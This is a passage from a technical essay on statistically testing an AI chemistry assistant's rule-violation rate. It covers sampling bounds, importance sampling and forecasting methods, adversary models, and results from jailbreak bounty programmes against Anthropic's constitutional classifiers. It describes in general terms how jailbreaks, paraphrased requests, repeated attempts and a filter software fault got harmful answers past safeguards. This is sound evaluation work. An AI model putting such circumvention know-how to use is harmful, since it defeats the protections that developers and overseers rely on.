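Suppose the assistant breaks the rule in 3 of 2,995 test conversations. The developer trains it to refuse those three requests, reruns the test and finds no violations. The second result shows that the assistant now handles those three requests. It does not bound the violation rate at 1 in 1,000 for students' future conversations, because the developer changed the assistant to fit this sample.

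The remedy is to keep one set of conversations for development and another that the developers never see. A separate team can hold the second set, report the result and then retire those conversations from future acceptance tests. The retired conversations are still useful for training.

A milder form of the same problem arises when the developer tests ten finished versions on one hidden set and releases whichever passes. If all ten are bad, it is more likely that at least one will pass by chance than if the developer had tested only one. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives the standard correction for making M checks at once, replacing the zero-failure bound of −ln(α)/n with ln(M/α)/n. For ten versions at 95% confidence, the developer needs about 5,300 clean conversations per version. The correction works only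 if the developer finalized all ten versions before seeing any results.

### Changing the model after the test

A test result is valid only for the version that the developer tested. The IEC 61508 annex on the statistical evaluation of software applies this rule strictly. According to Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, engineers can use statistics from past operation only if the software has not changed at all.

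This applies even when the change is a repair. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the program for a long time afterwards without a failure. Retraining a language model calls for even more caution, since it can adjust millions of parameters that also affect answers to other questions.

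Statistical models called reliability growth models predict a program's failure rate from its history of failures and repairs. They can work well for modest targets, but further testing brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 time units between the 40th and the 130th failure. This estimate rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first and the remaining ones are harder to find.

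The developer should therefore freeze the version before the acceptance test and repeat the test with fresh conversations after any change to the model, the system prompt or the sampling settings. An automated test of 2,995 conversations is short enough to repeat for every release. If the developer releases a new version every month and wants at most a 5% risk of wrongly passing any of the year's twelve versions, the same correction as before raises the number to about 5,480 clean conversations per release.

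A few changes can't increase the violation rate. One example, in conversations with a single answer, is adding a filter that can only replace an answer with a fixed refusal. The old upper bound still holds for those conversations, although the developer has to repeat the test for wrongful refusals. In longer conversations the bound may no longer hold, because a student who gets a refusal may rephrase the question, and the answer to the new question may be a violation.

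## Estimating violation rates too small to count

Direct testing requires far more samples when a developer wants a much stricter bound than 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate of at most 1 in a million would take 150 months of the chemistry assistant's relevant traffic. To try to estimate such small rates from fewer samples, some researchers make violations artificially common and then correct for it, some extrapolate from the worst prompts, and some add up the probabilities the model assigns to its own answers.

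The violation probability for a single prompt x is v(x), and the requirement limits r, the average of v(x) over the input distribution D. A low v(x) for one prompt doesn't show that r is low.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) started this line of work by estimating a rate over a distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton fed random inputs to very small language models, with one to four layers, and measured how often a particular token scored highest as the next token. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, then tested which methods could come close with only 65,536 runs. The models always chose the highest-scoring token, so all the randomness came from the inputs. Much of the later work instead fixes the prompt and studies the randomness in the answers.

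### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to each of five open-weight models. The requests contained no jailbreaks. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding, then 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

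| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of answers. But the share of requests with a harmful answer rose steadily with the number of samples, so repeated sampling explains much of the difference. It also changed the ranking of the models, with Llama-3.1-8B looking safer than Qwen2.5-7B after a few samples per request but less safe after 1,000.

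The 74% is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer among 10,000, not a violation rate. A request counts towards it whether 1 or 9,000 of those answers were harmful. If each of the requests counted had produced exactly one harmful answer, the average violation rate across all requests would be 7.4 in 100,000, well within the assistant's bound of 1 in 1,000.

The figure also depends heavily on the judge. A judge with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would flag at least one harmless answer for about 63% of requests. The Olmo result makes it less likely that false alarms explain Llama's figure. If false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, a judge with a rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have flagged more than Olmo's 17.9% of requests. At a rate of 1 in 50,000, false alarms could account for only about 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points, although the judge may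 make more mistakes on Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is too slow for routine testing. Angell and colleagues therefore draw answers from a modified version of the model that breaks the rule more often, and weight each answer to undo the effect of the modification. Statisticians call this importance sampling. For k answers y₁ to yₖ from the modified version, the estimate is

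v(x) ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ [p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)] · J(yᵢ)

Here p is the probability of the answer under the original model, q is its probability under the modified version, and J is 1 if the judge finds a violation and 0 otherwise. The software calculates p and q by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

Suppose the assistant gives the forbidden instructions in 1 of 10,000 answers to some request, and the modified version gives them in half of its answers. If each violating answer is 5,000 times as likely under the modified version, it gets a weight of 1/5,000. A sample of 500 answers from the modified version would contain about 250 violations, and the estimate would be 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original assistant would find no violations about 95% of the time.

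Angell and colleagues report that their importance sampling estimates match those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also used the method to estimate how often two models flattered the user or invented facts in response to ordinary requests. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and it helped most when the behaviour was rare.

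The comparison is less informative for the smallest rates. If a request produces one violation in 10,000 answers, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also left requests out of the comparison if direct sampling had found no violations. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and no one has checked these by counting.

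The formula is correct on average if the modified version can produce every violating answer the original can, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose that half of the assistant's violations are written as prose and half as tables, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The modified version produces the prose violations half the time but the tables only once in 100,000 answers. A test of 500 answers will almost certainly contain no tables, so the estimate will be about half the true rate, and nothing in the answers will reveal the error. About one test in 200 will contain a table, which has a weight of 5 and raises the estimate to about a hundred times the true rate. Nazeri and colleagues similarly object that such estimates come without a guarantee of their accuracy.

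Other methods sample from the original model. *Weighted Ensemble*, first used in physical simulations, directs more of the sampling to partial answers that seem more likely to lead to the rare output. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies it to rare outputs such as toxic stories. A related technique, splitting, divides a rare event into stages. If 1 sample in 10 reaches the first stage, 1 in 10 of those reaches the second, and so on for six stages, the event has a probability of 1 in a million. A tester can estimate each of the six shares from a few hundred samples.

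### From one request to all conversations

An accurate v(x) for one wording of a request is not enough, because rewording the request can change v(x) enormously. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 313 requests. It did so for 309 and refused the other four, which concerned biological hazards. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Qwen2.5-7B had an estimated 0.02% chance of answering it harmfully, but a 45% chance for the paraphrase "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?"

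That case is extreme because it compares the original with the worst of 25 versions, but direct sampling supports the general pattern. When Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst paraphrases.

The violation rate for the one wording a tester chose can be far from the average over all wordings. If 25 wordings were equally common, and 24 had a violation probability of 0.02% while the last had 45%, the average would be 1.8%. Nearly all of that average would come from the last wording, and it would be about 90 times the rate for each of the others.

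Importance sampling over answers therefore saves the most samples when many prompts each carry a small risk. If every prompt that seeks the instructions had a violation probability of 1 in 1,000, a precise estimate for one prompt would also be a precise estimate of r. But if 1 prompt in 1,000 always produced a violation and the rest never did, r would be the same, and a precise estimate for one prompt would be almost no help in estimating it. The developer would need 2,995 randomly chosen prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one of the bad ones, the same number as in the ordinary zero-failure test. No method that draws prompts at random from D and examines each one separately can confirm the bound with fewer prompts, however precisely it measures them, unless the developer assumes something about the prompts that weren't drawn.

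Testers can also apply importance sampling to the prompts. In the earlier example of pasted spreadsheets, 1 in 500 of the conversations that seek the instructions contained a table, and the assistant broke the rule in half of these. If the developer knows about this weakness, it can draw half of its test from conversations with tables and give each a weight of 0.002/0.5, or 0.004. A test of 100 conversations would then have about 50 with tables and about 25 violations among them, for an estimate of 25 × 0.004 / 100, or 1 in 1,000. This estimate leaves out violations in conversations without tables, which the other half of the test must measure.

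Wu and Hilton automated the search for weak inputs by following the model's gradients, which indicate how changing a token would alter the scores. Their two gradient-based methods beat every alternative they tried. Both methods require the probability of each input under D, which was easy to calculate for random strings of tokens but would be hard for students' messages. They also depend on finding an input that triggers the output. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that the search often finds no such input for the rarest outputs, so the estimate is zero.

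Wu and Hilton point out that an output's probability can be easy to estimate even when finding an input that produces it is infeasible. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns any input into a number that looks random, so anyone can estimate the probability of a particular number by treating the output as random. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activations, which doesn't require finding a triggering input. In their tests, this was less accurate than searching for such inputs but more accurate than direct sampling.

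Parulekar and Liu, who worked with the same kind of small models, add that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate wastes effort on a false alarm. Their own method, a form of splitting, often did best when they penalised both errors about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. A developer who has to keep the violation rate below a bound has reason to prefer scoring that penalises underestimates more heavily.

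### Forecasting the worst prompt in a larger sample

Hydrologists use extreme value theory to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. They assume that the largest floods follow a regular pattern. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the same theory to predict how likely the worst prompt in a large sample is to produce a violation.

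They measure v(x) for each prompt in a small test and keep the ten highest values. Let Q(n) be the level of v(x) that only 1 prompt in n reaches. They transform each value into −log(−log v(x)), which for the highest values should lie roughly on a straight line against log n. The line implies that

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants fitted to the ten values. Each time n grows tenfold, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor.

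Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts to the assistant, 1 prompt in 100 has a violation probability of at least 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 reaches 1 in 10,000. In base 10, −log Q has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, it will be about 2.7 for 1 prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for 1 in 100,000. The forecast violation probabilities for the worst prompts at those two scales are therefore about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. The assistant receives 100,000 relevant conversations in five months, so the developer should expect a student to find a wording in that time that causes a violation about once in 60 attempts, although no wording in the test came close to that rate.

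Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts with 100,000 generated requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, the extreme value method had an average error of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted one curve to all the values had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method.

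These errors are large for a requirement with a numerical bound, but developers can still use the forecasts as an early warning and to estimate the chance of at least one violation among many prompts. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt has a high violation probability.

In most of their experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a revealing keyword within it, instead of v(x) as defined here, because sampling thousands of answers per request would have taken too much compute. Paraphrases of the sentence didn't count. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts remained fairly accurate, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed one half.

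Angell and colleagues suggest using their importance sampling estimates in place of the single sentence. Their own forecast is simpler and doesn't extrapolate the tail. If F(t) is the share of test prompts with a violation probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is 1 − F(t)ⁿ. For example, if 1 test prompt in 1,000 exceeds 10%, there is about an 86% chance that at least one of 2,000 new prompts will. They fitted F to 30% of their paraphrases and predicted the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test because they split the paraphrases at random, so rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups. The formula also gives a chance of zero for any t above the highest violation probability among the test prompts, which is where an extreme value forecast would be most useful.

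Both forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test a shift in the distribution, and their largest forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test. A fit to ten points is also sensitive to which prompts were sampled.

### Adding up the answers that break the rule

Nazeri and colleagues avoid statistical uncertainty by calculating probabilities instead of counting samples. They search the tree of possible answers to one prompt for openings that the judge labels harmful. The total probability of the harmful openings they find is a lower bound on v(x).

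Suppose the search finds two separate harmful openings, with probabilities of 4 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000. The violation probability for this prompt is at least 5 in 10,000, and any harmful openings the search missed could only add to it. The search uses signals inside the model to look for likely violations. If those signals are misleading, the bound may be lower, but it still holds.

The search generated 1,000 tokens and gave a lower bound of 1.3 in a million on the violation rate for a question about robbing a bank, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at a temperature of 0.4. Direct sampling with the same number of tokens found no violations, so its 95% Clopper–Pearson interval ran from zero to 10%. For other prompts and settings, the search gave non-zero lower bounds as small as about 10⁻³⁴, and a few bounds of zero.

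If the judge is right, any positive lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer refutes the claim that the model never gives one, but a lower bound as small as 10⁻³⁴ doesn't refute the claim that the probability is at most 1 in 1,000. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful answers they found that the model "cannot be certified for safety", which is true only if safety means a violation probability of zero.

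If a lower bound on the violation probability is above the permitted rate, the requirement is refuted. A lower bound below that rate doesn't confirm the requirement, because the true probability could be just above the bound or close to 1. Searching longer and still finding little doesn't confirm it either, since the search may have covered the wrong branches.

The requirement also limits an average over prompts, so a high lower bound for one prompt isn't always enough to refute it. If L(x) is the lower bound for prompt x, the developer has to show that Σₓ D(x) · L(x) exceeds ε. For example, if one exact wording makes up 1% of the conversations that seek the instructions and has a lower bound of 12%, then r is at least 1.2 in 1,000 and the assistant fails. If it makes up only 0.1%, it adds 0.12 in 1,000, and the developer needs more prompts to refute the requirement.

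The search also returns the harmful answers, which a developer can use to retrain the model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) calls the study of such outputs "rare event exploration" and treats it as separate from estimating how often they occur. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' experiments, the search found an odd, improbable first token that regularly led the model to give a harmful answer and that ordinary sampling would hardly ever have found.

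### Bounds from both sides

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper bound as well. Beaver, the tool that gave the higher leak rates in the Lumos experiments, divides the total probability of all possible answers to a prompt among those that keep the rule, those that break it, and those it hasn't resolved. If these have probabilities of 60%, 5% and 35%, the violation probability is at least 5% and at most 40%.

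At each step, Beaver takes the most probable unresolved answer. If the answer is complete, the judge checks it. Otherwise, Beaver extends it by one token in every possible way. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search order can resolve every answer above a chosen probability with fewer model runs. The bounds hold no matter when the tester stops, and they need no confidence level.

Tight bounds are difficult to reach because many improbable answers can have a large total probability. If 300 unresolved answers each have a probability of 1 in 2,000, they add 15 percentage points to the upper bound. In tests of whether Qwen3-4B would write toxic text, the average lower and upper bounds on the violation probability were about 9% and 32%. To confirm a bound of 1 in 1,000 for a prompt, Beaver would have to resolve enough answers that the violating and unresolved ones have a total probability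 below 0.1%.

Wadhwa and colleagues used a much looser standard, calling a prompt risky if its violation probability was above 10%. They drew 300 prompts for each of three tasks, combining ordinary requests with system prompts meant to make the model misbehave. They classified each prompt with Beaver and used a Clopper–Pearson interval to extend the results to the whole distribution. In the privacy task, a violation was an answer containing an email address from the Enron collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in that task were risky for each of five models.

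This result can refute a requirement over the same prompts. If at least 42% of the prompts have a violation probability above 10%, the average over all the prompts is above 4.2%, which is 42 times a bound of 1 in 1,000. The opposite result would not have confirmed that bound, because a prompt with a violation probability of 10% could still count as safe.

Wadhwa and colleagues report that Beaver identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. But the sampling method also had to prove its result with certainty, by adding up the probabilities of the distinct answers it had seen. An ordinary confidence interval, which allows some chance of error, would compete much better. If a prompt has a 70% violation probability, ten sampled answers would typically include seven violations, which already puts the lower end of a 95% confidence interval at about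 35%. Beaver would remove the remaining chance of error for such a prompt, but it matters more for improbable answers that sampling rarely finds.

### Access, judges and longer conversations

Angell and colleagues' version of importance sampling requires the model's weights. So does Nazeri and colleagues' search, because it reads the model's internal activations. Beaver requires the probability of every possible next token. A developer that rents its model from a supplier may have none of these, and if so, the supplier would have to run these tests. Repeated sampling requires only ordinary access to the model, so the developer could still make a forecast like Jones and colleagues' if it could afford enough answers.

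Judge errors can also have a larger effect than in direct testing. Suppose the original model is nine times as likely as the modified version to write a certain polite refusal. That refusal has a weight of 9, so if the judge wrongly flags it once in a test of 500 answers, it adds 1.8 percentage points to the estimate, far more than a true rate of 1 in 10,000. A search for harmful answers can also turn up harmless ones that the judge wrongly flags. In three of their experiments, Nazeri and colleagues used a short list of forbidden terms as the judge, so an answer could count as harmful just for naming a substance. People can at least check the few answers that contribute most to the result.

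The models were mostly small. Wu and Hilton's models had at most four layers, and the largest that Wadhwa and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues used commercial models, but from 2024. Wadhwa and colleagues limited answers to between 16 and 32 tokens, while an answer from the homework assistant might have several hundred. The number of possible answers grows with every token, so Beaver would leave more of the probability unresolved.

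A model that reasons before it answers can draft secure code in its reasoning and still give insecure code in its final answer. Wadhwa and colleagues tested two such models. When the drafted code was secure, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. A judge that read only the reasoning would have missed this risk.

The assistant's requirement counts whole conversations, while Angell and colleagues tested single questions. Their formula for longer conversations multiplies the weights from all the answers and uses a second model to play the user, but they haven't tested it. The multiplication could make estimates much less stable. If the original model were twice as likely as the modified version to give each of eight answers, the conversation would have a weight of 256. The simulated user would also have to ask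 follow-up questions as real students do, including students who rephrase after every refusal.

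## Adversary models: when inputs are chosen to cause a violation

The chemistry assistant's violation rate is an average over what ordinary students type, so it is a poor predictor of what happens when someone searches for wording that works. Suppose that 10 of the month's 20,000 conversations that seek the instructions use one particular wording, which succeeds 90% of the time, and that the other 19,990 never succeed. The developer should expect nine violations, or 0.45 per 1,000 conversations. The assistant therefore meets its bound of 1 in 1,000, even though anyone who knows the wording has a 90% chance of getting the instructions.

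More precise sampling wouldn't help, because 0.45 per 1,000 is the correct average over D. An attacker searches for wordings that cause violations instead of drawing from D, so the requirement needs a second clause, with its own bound, for attackers.

### Goal, knowledge, access and budget

An adversary model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and access to the system, and the limits on their time, money and number of attempts. The developer might write two for the assistant.

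| | Curious student | Determined outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One critical item for any listed substance | Every critical item for one listed substance |
| Knowledge | School chemistry and advice from public websites | A chemistry degree and a description of the assistant's filters |
| Access | One school account, typing by hand | Ten bought accounts and a program that sends messages |
| Budget | One evening and 100 messages | 200 hours, 50,000 messages and $5,000 |

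Changing any entry in the adversary model can change whether the system meets the requirement. For example, Wadhwa and colleagues point out that if the developer published the model's weights, an attacker could run the model without its filters. A test of the filtered product would then not show whether that attacker could cause a violation.

We can treat an attacker as a strategy, a rule for choosing the next message from everything he has seen so far. Let S(a) be the probability that strategy a reaches the goal within the budget, and let A be the class of all strategies that the adversary model allows. The strictest requirement limits the best of them:

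max S(a) ≤ ε, over all a in A

A requirement must specify the attacker's budget. If every attempt has at least some fixed chance of success, however small, an attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually succeed, so the maximum probability of a violation is 1.

Nobody can measure this maximum directly, because A includes strategies that no one has thought of yet. If testers find a strategy that works 30% of the time, the maximum is at least 30%, but it is still unknown if everything they try fails. Developers therefore test weaker claims about a fixed set of hostile prompts, a defined group of people, or how much effort a first success takes.

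### A thousand attempts

Someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a violation on each attempt can raise their overall chance by trying repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, the calculation is the same as for several answers in one conversation, and 1,000 attempts give a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, of at least one success. The chance reaches 95% after 2,995 attempts, which is also the number of conversations without a violation that the developer needs to show the bound. A program that sent one message a minute would make that many attempts in about two days.

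To keep an attacker's chance of causing a violation in 1,000 attempts to 1%, the developer would need a violation rate of about 1 in 100,000 per attempt. Limiting the number of attempts is often easier. If the rate is 1 in 1,000 and the software suspends an account after 20 attempts, an attacker has about a 2% chance with one account and about an 18% chance with ten.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose that 1 wording in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. Someone who picks a wording at random and repeats it 1,000 times has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a violation, while someone who picks a new one at random each time has a 63% chance.

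Learning from refusals, by contrast, raises an attacker's chance of success. If he starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt and learns enough from each refusal to raise that chance by 1% of its current value, he has about a 47% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts, compared with 18% if he learns nothing. Once he succeeds, his next attempt may be almost certain to work, and so may the first attempt by anyone he tells. The calculation for independent attempts can therefore be too high or too low, so the developer has to observe people attempting attacks.

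### A rate over a fixed set of hostile prompts

The test that takes the least effort keeps the methods of the earlier sections but replaces the students' conversations with hostile ones. Chaudhary and colleagues take this approach in their specification for prompts designed to elicit harm. The unit is still a prompt, so the number of tests needed doesn't change.

Anthropic used a test of this kind on its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that read a model's inputs and outputs and block forbidden material. The filters are trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions, aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. They set aside 5,681 that used methods absent from the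 filters' training. The model with the filters blocked more than 95% of these, compared with 14% for the same model without them.

The usual margin of error for that many prompts is well under one percentage point, but that is too small here because the prompts combined a limited stock of methods and concerned only ten questions. Like the paraphrases, they carry less information than the same number of independent prompts would.

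A fixed set of prompts is useful for comparing two versions of a filter, because both face the same prompts. But it doesn't capture how an attacker changes approach after a refusal. A 5% success rate over the set also doesn't mean that an attacker has a 5% chance of success, since an attacker who learns which prompts succeed will use only those. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a paper published on 13 November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops.

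### The share of testers who succeed

The developer can count people instead of prompts. A claim for the assistant might read, "With 95% confidence, fewer than 5% of chemistry undergraduates at ten named universities can obtain a violation within eight hours, using one account each."

The zero-failure rule applies to this claim, with one tester as the unit. If 5% of the group could succeed, the chance that 59 independently drawn testers would all fail is

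0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

which is just under 5%. If none of the 59 succeeds, the developer can therefore reject every share of 5% or more. With 58 testers the chance is 5.1%, so 59 is the minimum. It doesn't matter how many messages each person sends. If each sends 500, the developer has 29,500 messages but still only 59 tests.

If one of the 59 succeeds, the upper bound rises to about 8%. To allow for one success and keep the original bound, a developer has to recruit 93 people. Tighter bounds take more testers, even if none of them succeeds. Showing that fewer than 1% would succeed takes 299 testers, and lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, who would spend almost 24,000 hours in total at eight hours each.

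"Independently drawn" is the hardest condition to meet. The developer needs a list of the group to draw from at random, and must persuade those drawn to take part, give them a reason to try hard, and stop them from sharing notes. A bounty programme attracts people who are better at causing violations than the average undergraduate, which makes the test harder, but volunteers aren't a random sample of any group the developer could name.

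Anthropic's largest published test with people shows the difference. Sharma and colleagues ran it in partnership with HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. From 800 applicants they invited 405, chosen for their experience, available time and ethical judgement, and they estimate that 183 took an active part. Their adversary model was unusually explicit:

- The goal was a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
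- The testers knew how the system was built.
- They had ordinary chat access and, for most of the programme, one chance to resubmit after learning which of their answers had passed.
- Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in total.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and warn that this may be too high because it relies partly on the testers' own figures. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

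The zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of 1.6% for 183 people, which would be valid if they were a random sample with equal budgets. Here "active" meant at least 15 queries and three blocks, so the 183 may include both people who gave up after an hour and people who worked for weeks. Sharma and colleagues describe the testers as only a subset of potential adversaries. They add that the payment rule, which rewarded answers with half the detail, gave testers no reason to look for a stronger attack.

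The choice of goal matters even more. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question at the half-detail standard, and four answered the hardest. Sharma and colleagues reasonably count only universal jailbreaks, because a non-expert would need reliable, detailed help with nearly every step of a long process. But the homework assistant's rule counts a single correct critical item as a violation, so a system with dozens of partial successes could easily fail it.

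Some of those successes were doubtful. The testers had mostly found ways to score well with the automated judge, and Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unrestricted model's. The developer should therefore have chemists read every reported success.

One report did appear to contain answers to all ten questions. A software fault had let a short stretch of text through after the filter flagged it, and Sharma and colleagues excluded the report because the filter itself had worked. That is reasonable in a study of filters, but a requirement on the whole product should count such a case, because the student receives the text whichever part failed.

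The tested prototype was also impractical, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. At that rate, the homework assistant would refuse 880,000 of its 2 million monthly conversations, though it is allowed only 9,900 wrongful refusals. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but it was tested only automatically, including on the 5,681 prompts described above. The study therefore did not show that any one version could both withstand human testers and refuse few ordinary users.

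Even a perfectly drawn sample of 59 testers has only a 45% chance of including anyone from the most skilled 1% of the population it is drawn from. The testers also work alone, whereas real users talk to each other. If 1 person in 100 can find a working method and then posts it, the share of users who can find it alone no longer matters much.

### The effort needed for a first success

Testers who expect to succeed eventually can measure how long it takes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, does this in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than 7 hours on the later one. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so a pass-or-fail result would not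 have shown this improvement.

The comparison has one success per system, so it doesn't show how much the time varies between experts or attempts. The times also don't transfer to other topics. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, gives times of about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer who wants to specify a minimum effort for the assistant's listed substances therefore has to measure it on those substances. A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to attack. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to attack.

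Effort can also be measured in money, which combines working time, accounts and computing in one figure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. The testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A failure to break a model is evidence only up to the largest budget the testers tried, so a requirement has to state that amount.

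The main weakness of this measure is that only the first attacker has to make the effort. In AISI's comparison, the expert spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a weakness that was already public. The system that took 7 hours needed a new attack, but if someone published that attack, other people might need only minutes to use it until the developer fixed the problem. New tools can also reduce the effort. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A minimum that was measured earlier, in hours of manual expert work, gives no assurance against someone who has such a tool.

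### Four versions of one defence

Anthropic repeated its human tests as it redesigned the filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used eight questions instead of ten. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

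| Version of the filters | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads each answer with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter that refers suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| The same, with a first stage that reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

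The version with separate filters has the same basic design as the 2025 prototype, which no one had broken in thousands of hours, but that result did not hold for this more usable version. Testers found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours by their own account. The new version refused far less traffic than the prototype, which may explain much of the difference, but the questions and the guarded model had also changed.

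Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the final version received 1,736 hours of testing. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. They call this version the most robust of the four, and it has the lowest rate, 0.005 vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts. But it also received the fewest attempts, 198,000. If its true rate of universal jailbreaks had been the same as that of the version with separate filters, that many attempts would still have produced none about a third of the time. The gap in high-risk vulnerabilities, 13 against 1, could also be due to chance, since a gap at least this large would arise about 15% of the time if the two rates were equal. The evidence is weaker still because attempts by the same tester are related.

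We can make a similar estimate from the hours of testing. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour, finding none in 1,736 hours means, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes at least 580 hours on average. That is about 15 weeks of full-time work, a serious obstacle for a curious student but not for a funded group. Assuming a constant rate probably makes the system look safer than it is, because people who work on one target for months get better at attacking it.

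Cunningham and colleagues also report that nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the version that refers suspicious cases to a stronger filter, but that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The two results are consistent because the experts were outside the tested class of attackers and had different resources. If a requirement had named only "red-teamers" as its adversary, whether the system met it would have depended on which red-teamers the developer hired.

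Refusals had fallen a long way by then. The final version flagged 0.05% of a month's real traffic in a trial that ended on 1 January 2026. If the homework assistant refused conversations at that rate, it would refuse about 1,000 a month. It would probably refuse more, because its users ask only about chemistry, and Sharma and colleagues found that their filters raised refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions.

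### What SOTIF leaves to security engineers

Safety engineering supplies most of the testable form but can't supply the adversary clause. ISO's SOTIF standard covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention, but excludes cybersecurity threats and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse. It refers engineers to ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities.

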